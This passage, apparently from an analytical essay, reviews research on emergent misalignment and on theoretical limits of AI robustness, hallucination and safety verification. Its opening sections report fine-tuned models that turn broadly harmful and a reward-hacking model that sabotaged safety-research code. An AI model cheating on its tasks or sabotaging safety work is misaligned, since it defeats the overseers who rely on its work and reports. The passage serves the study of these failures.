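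Other groups soon reproduced the effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. The effect appeared even in models with half a billion parameters. Betley and colleagues reported rates of up to 50 per cent for newer models when they published their work in *Nature* in January 2026.

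In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar effect in reinforcement learning on coding tasks like those the company uses. They gave a model information about how to cheat on the tasks. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research in 12 per cent of tests.

At least two rules fit Betley and colleagues' training data: the broad rule "be harmful" and the narrower rule "write insecure code, but otherwise behave normally". Turner, Soligo and colleagues used the bad medical advice to investigate why training finds the broad rule. To produce a model that was harmful only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution reached a lower training loss for a given size of change to the model, and it was more robust to random disturbances. This suggests that the broad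 solution is easier for the model to learn.

Even a small difference in complexity could strongly favour the broad rule. If the restriction to medicine takes eight more bits to specify, a prior that halves the probability for each bit favours the broad rule by 256 to 1. Examples of good behaviour on other subjects can change those odds, but more bad medical advice can't, because both rules fit it equally well.

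Researchers at OpenAI proposed a different explanation in 2025, in which pretraining on human writing teaches a model to imitate many characters and fine-tuning on harmful examples makes the bad ones more prominent. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strong when the model processed text by or about morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model misaligned, and weakening it reduced the misalignment. The two explanations are compatible, since a character that the model can already imitate takes little further training to bring out. If both are right, though, the broad rule is simple because of what the model learned in pretraining.

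The experiment with the security class suggests that the apparent intention behind the examples matters too. The Anthropic researchers found further evidence for this when they stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

The headline rates may exaggerate the problem. On a broader set of questions that Betley and colleagues fixed in advance, GPT-4o's rate was about 6 per cent. Another language model judged the answers, many of which sounded like a film villain's. The fine-tuned models answered most questions normally, so these results are much better evidence of a broad change in behaviour than of a consistent hidden goal.

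The same tendency can spread good behaviour. The OpenAI researchers found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour, even when the examples came from a different subject. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022 on instructions written almost entirely in English, also learned to follow instructions in other languages. But it gave informative answers even when the information was harmful, which Rohin Shah and colleagues list as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

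## Limits that hold for every function

Some impossibility theorems cover every function in a class, so they apply to any trained network in that class, whatever the bias of its training. An argument based on such a theorem doesn't depend on trained networks resembling most functions. Critics can dispute only the theorem's assumptions and how much its conclusion matters. Such theorems exist for adversarial examples, for fitting noisy data smoothly, for false answers by language models and for checking whether a system is safe.

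### Concentration of measure

About 5 per cent of the Earth's northern hemisphere lies within 320 kilometres of the equator, which is 0.05 times the Earth's radius. On a sphere in 10,001 dimensions, more than 99.9999 per cent of the hemisphere lies within the same relative distance. If the sphere's radius is 1, the squares of a point's 10,001 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate, including the point's height above the equator, is typically about 0.01 in size.

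This is an example of concentration of measure, and it holds for any set that covers at least half of the sphere. Paul Lévy proved that if we add every point within a given distance of such a set, the enlarged set covers at least as much of the sphere as a hemisphere enlarged by the same distance.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this to classifiers. Suppose a classifier gives a certain label to at most half of the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, so almost every point is close to one of them. For a random example of the class in question, the probability that the classifier gets it wrong, or can be made to by a move of at most ε along the surface, is at least

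1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n−1)ε²/2)

where n is the number of dimensions and V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the sphere. With V = 1, n = 10,001 and ε = 0.05, this is more than 99.999 per cent. Two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.57 apart.

This bound applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts every change of label as a failure, including the correct change when an input crosses a true boundary. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, count only changed inputs that the classifier gets wrong. If it errs on 1 per cent of the 10,001-dimensional sphere, the points within 0.023 of an error cover at least half the sphere, and those within 0.047 cover 99 per cent. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only raises the second distance to about 0.07. So on data like these, almost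 every input has an error nearby even if errors are very rare.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved similar results for many other spaces. For example, if each input is 10,000 random bits and the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, changing about 230 bits can turn almost any input into one it misclassifies.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth generator makes each image from a list of d random Gaussian numbers. Suppose that moving the list by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L, and that no label covers more than half of the images. Then for more than 80 per cent of images, a change of at most 2L alters the classifier's answer. If L = 1, d = 10,001 and the images have the same average length as the lists, 2L is about 2 per cent of that length.

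The theorem would apply to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues therefore conclude that if people can withstand such small changes, a smooth generator with many dimensions can't be an accurate model of natural images.

### Whether real images are spread out

These theorems can fail to guarantee anything when the data lie in a very small part of the space. On the 10,001-dimensional sphere, the region more than 2.7 degrees north of the equator covers about a millionth of the total area. If one class lies in this region and the other in the matching region in the south, a classifier that divides the sphere at the equator gets every example right and withstands any change shorter than 0.047. V is then close to a million, so the bound from Shafahi and colleagues is below zero and guarantees nothing.

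In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved general versions of this. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies mostly in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. A robust classifier does exist if all the classes lie mostly in sets that are far enough apart, though the proof doesn't give a way to learn it.

Real images seem to fill very little of the space of possible images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest box they could fit around each class in sets of images, including photographs of seeds and food, at several resolutions. At 96 by 96 pixels, a typical class of seeds filled about one part in 10^35,000 of the space. For classes this small, the bound again guarantees nothing.

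Yet their attacks became easier as the resolution rose. Fooling one classifier on 90 per cent of the seed photographs took an average squared change per pixel value that was ten times smaller at 400 by 400 pixels than at 64 by 64. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the networks.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much of classifiers' vulnerability to small image changes concentration could explain. A leading CIFAR-10 classifier of the time got 13 per cent of ordinary images wrong, and 53 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The researchers looked for an error set of about the same size that an attacker could move as few other images as possible into. They found one that covered 14 per cent of images, rising to only 29 per cent under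 attack. Concentration therefore can't account for the 24-point gap between 29 and 53 per cent.

Training might never find a classifier with exactly those errors. But in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained a record-setting classifier that got only about 26 per cent wrong under attack, so at least half of the earlier classifier's errors were avoidable.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on how smoothly a model can fit noisy data. Suppose there are n training examples with d inputs each, and the labels are partly random. A model with p parameters fits them so closely that its average error is below the noise level, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Then, with high probability, its steepest slope is at least roughly

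√(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the error is below the noise.

About n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but keeping the slope of the fitted function small takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of input values per example. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, so about 60,000 parameters can be enough to fit them, but keeping the slope small takes about 47 million. A model with only 60,000 parameters would have a slope of at least about 28 somewhere.

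The proof is easiest to follow when every label is a coin flip between 1 and −1:

1. Take one function whose steepest slope is L. By concentration of measure, its output is nearly the same for almost all inputs, so it can't often be close to both 1 and −1. For one of the two labels, the chance that it matches a given example is at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. The chance that it fits all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
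3. The chance that any of N such functions fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters of limited size and precision can compute roughly e^p different functions.
4. If p is much smaller than nd/L², this total is close to zero, so almost certainly no function in the family fits.

This argument counts functions without assuming they are equally likely. It shows that the family contains no smooth function, so training can't find one, however strongly it is biased toward smoothness.

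Larger models have an advantage here, because multiplying the number of parameters by 100 divides the minimum slope by ten, whereas Yao claims that greater capability makes safety harder to reach. Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust classifiers for ImageNet might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, the largest models that researchers had trained for robustness had about one billion. The 10 to 100 billion figure is a rough guess because it depends on how many dimensions the images effectively have.

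Size alone isn't enough to make a model robust, though. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) describes a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues in which models built on fixed random features stay fragile however large they are.

The law applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that it doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level, and that early stopping has helped in experiments.

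The law also assumes that the inputs are concentrated in the way that points on a sphere are. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) dropped this assumption and obtained the weaker bound √(n/p), which lacks the factor d. They also proved a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it grows only as n^(1/d), which is 1.01 for MNIST. Peter shows that a milder form of concentration is enough for the original law if there are enough examples relative to the number of parameters.

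Other work extended the law to more kinds of model. Bubeck and Sellke had limited the size of the weights. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) removed this limit for networks with one hidden layer and activations such as ReLU, though the resulting bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg and colleagues (2026) proved a version for classifiers, which also need on the order of n × d parameters.

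The law sets a minimum for the steepest slope, which may occur in a tiny part of the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even if its average squared slope is exponentially small. So the law can show that an undersized model has a weak point, but not that weak points are common.

### Hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it states a falsehood as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli argue that no computable model can avoid this. They number the possible models and questions, and define a world in which the correct answer to question k differs from the answers that models 1 to k give. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and on every later question. Every model on the list makes infinitely many errors, however its developers trained it.

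But the theorem's world is designed to contradict the models. A model that names Paris as the capital of France is wrong there only if the definition makes another answer correct. The theorem applies to our world only where the models likewise cannot compute all the correct answers. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. However, a large enough table could hold all the correct answers to questions up to any fixed length. "I don't know" also counts as a hallucination under the theorem whenever the question has a different correct answer.

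*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives a statistical argument about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, a standard statistical estimate is that the model has never seen about 20 per cent of the birthdays it will be asked for. A guess at an unseen birthday is right about once in 365 times, so the model will get roughly 20 per cent of the birthdays it is asked for wrong. A bias towards simplicity can't prevent these errors, because there is no rule to learn.

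The argument assumes that the model has only been pretrained and that its probabilities match those of its training text. Such a model will usually answer when asked for a date, because people in that text mostly state dates and seldom admit that they don't know them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucination by answering only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replying "I don't know".

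They partly blame the way researchers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. They propose telling models in advance how many points an error will lose. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average.

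Leading models differ widely in how often they abstain rather than guess. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In "Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..." (October 2026), the firm gave rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. The theorem of Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli covers all four models, so it can't explain the differences. These rates don't measure knowledge, since a model that knows very little can get a low rate by abstaining.

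### Undecidability and hardness of verification

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can determine, for every AI system, whether it is safe. Given any program, we can build an AI system that runs the program and then, if it stops, does something harmful. A procedure that could tell whether every such system is safe could also tell whether every program stops.

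Großmann cites several results of this kind. Agarwal (2026) shows that checking whether a system satisfies an alignment property on every input is undecidable for architectures that can run any program. For feedforward networks it is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient in every case. Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied simplified transformers in which each attention step looks at a single position. Checking even simple properties of these is EXPSPACE-complete, which means every method needs exponential memory in the worst cases. This memory requirement doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture about computation.

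A network of fixed size with a limited input length can compute only finitely many outputs, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. But there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so trying them all is infeasible.

Like Yao's coNP-completeness result, these theorems concern the worst case. Every checking procedure fails or becomes impractical on some systems, but a given system may still be safe and easy to check, such as a program that prints "no" and stops. Undecidability rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. A checker can still avoid approving unsafe systems by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe, and developers can choose to build systems they know how to check.

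Großmann replies that worst cases are the right standard for anyone who wants a general guarantee. That is reasonable for an inspector who must judge every system companies submit, but less reasonable for one who can demand a proof with each submission.

Großmann also cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. This shows that filtering can't protect every possible model, but it leaves open whether filtering can protect the models that companies actually train.

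### Telling these limits from genericity arguments

Both kinds of argument can contain the words "almost every", so it helps to check what those words apply to.

| Argument | What it covers without exception | Where "almost every" or "some" comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of measure | Classifiers | Almost every input |
| Law of robustness | Functions in the family | Almost every noisy training set |
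| Diagonal argument | Computable models | Some possible world |
| Undecidability | Checking procedures | Some AI system |
| Genericity argument | Nothing | Almost every function, network or goal |

Another test is whether an argument still holds if training finds the best function in the class. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues does, provided the data are spread out. The argument that a typical Boolean function gets unseen rows wrong fails this test, because the best function in that class is the correct one.

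Both kinds of argument can use the same mathematics. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also uses concentration of measure, but applies it to networks with random weights, so a conclusion about trained networks would still need the transfer step.

A single argument can also combine both kinds of reasoning. Maier and colleagues argue that trained models almost surely fall short of their objective, for reasons that don't depend on how many functions fail. But to argue that models will keep failing on unfamiliar inputs, they add that "vastly more predictors" fit the training data than are optimal. This is a counting argument, so it needs evidence about which of those predictors training favours.

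Yao's "Enumeration Paradox" is harder to classify. Yao observes that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for good behaviour. Teaching a system those rules would take examples that cover every context, and producing those examples would require the missing list. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

The paradox assumes that a learner needs examples of every case to get a rule right. In the truth-table example, the learner that preferred functions of few inputs found the correct function after seeing only 64 of the 128 rows. The paradox therefore applies only to learners whose biases don't suit the rule, and whether real networks are among them depends on their training.
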